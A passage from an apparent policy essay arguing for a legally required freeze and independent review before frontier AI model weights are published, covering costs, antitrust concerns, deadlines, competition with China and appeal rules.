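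However, this assumes that the reviewers never block a safe model. If they permanently blocked a fifth of safe models, nearly $400 million in benefits would be lost, and most of the advantage would disappear. If the delay cost more than about $980 million, even a perfect review would not be worth it.

A law that applies to every developer has another advantage over voluntary pauses. A company that pauses alone may lose ground to its rivals, and companies that agree to slow down together may face an antitrust suit. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that subscribers filed such a suit against the four companies in September. The subscribers do not object to a company slowing down on its own. Nor do they object to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI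 and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). In late October, the parties were still arguing over whether SpaceXAI could take its part of the case to arbitration (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). Companies that only obey a legally required freeze would have a much better defence, because they would not need to make an agreement.

The statute would have to ban publication during the review, fund enough reviewers, set a deadline and say what happens if the reviewers miss it. If the developer could then publish, a government could defeat the rule by underfunding the review office, but if the ban continued, the office could block a model by doing nothing. A reasonable compromise would be one short extension, after which the developer could ask a judge to decide.

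The freeze could not stop a developer in another country from publishing its own model, which anyone could then download. The Trump administration has avoided large-scale AI regulation partly because it fears losing ground to China. That fear is a stronger objection to a halt on training than to a freeze on publishing weights, because American companies could keep training and selling their services during the review. Publishing the weights would also give Chinese competitors the model for free.

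### Stricter procedure for the final decision

The reasoning in *Woodson* implies that publishing a model's weights should require a stricter procedure than offering the model as a service, because publication is final. The White House Accord that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in September 2026 calls for companies to commission outside safety checks, but EconoTimes notes that the accord has no mandatory timeline or sanction.

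A statute could require approval from reviewers whom the developer does not choose or pay directly. They would need access to the model and to unpublished test results, and they would have to decide whether publication is too dangerous. Death penalty safeguards show how easily a procedure can leave out the main question, and an AI review would do the same if the reviewers only checked that the developer had followed its own framework.

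The reviewers should also give written reasons, leaving out details that would help an attacker, and anyone who disagrees should be able to publish a dissent. This would partly address Johnson's concern about scientists who keep their doubts to themselves. It would not solve the shortage of independent experts, because many people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them.

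A right of appeal could easily favor developers. If reviewers wrongly refuse a model, its developer will appeal because it is losing money. Nobody has the same incentive to appeal when reviewers wrongly approve a dangerous model, even though that is the mistake that can't be reversed. The law should therefore let the attorney general or a dissenting reviewer appeal an approval, and require the developer to keep the weights private until the appeal ends. A short deadline would stop opponents from using appeals to delay every release.

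A refusal can be temporary. The developer could apply again if it improved the safeguards or if a rival published a similar model, and it could keep offering the service in the meantime. This would reduce the harm from blocking safe models by mistake, and how people used the service would give the reviewers better evidence for the next decision.
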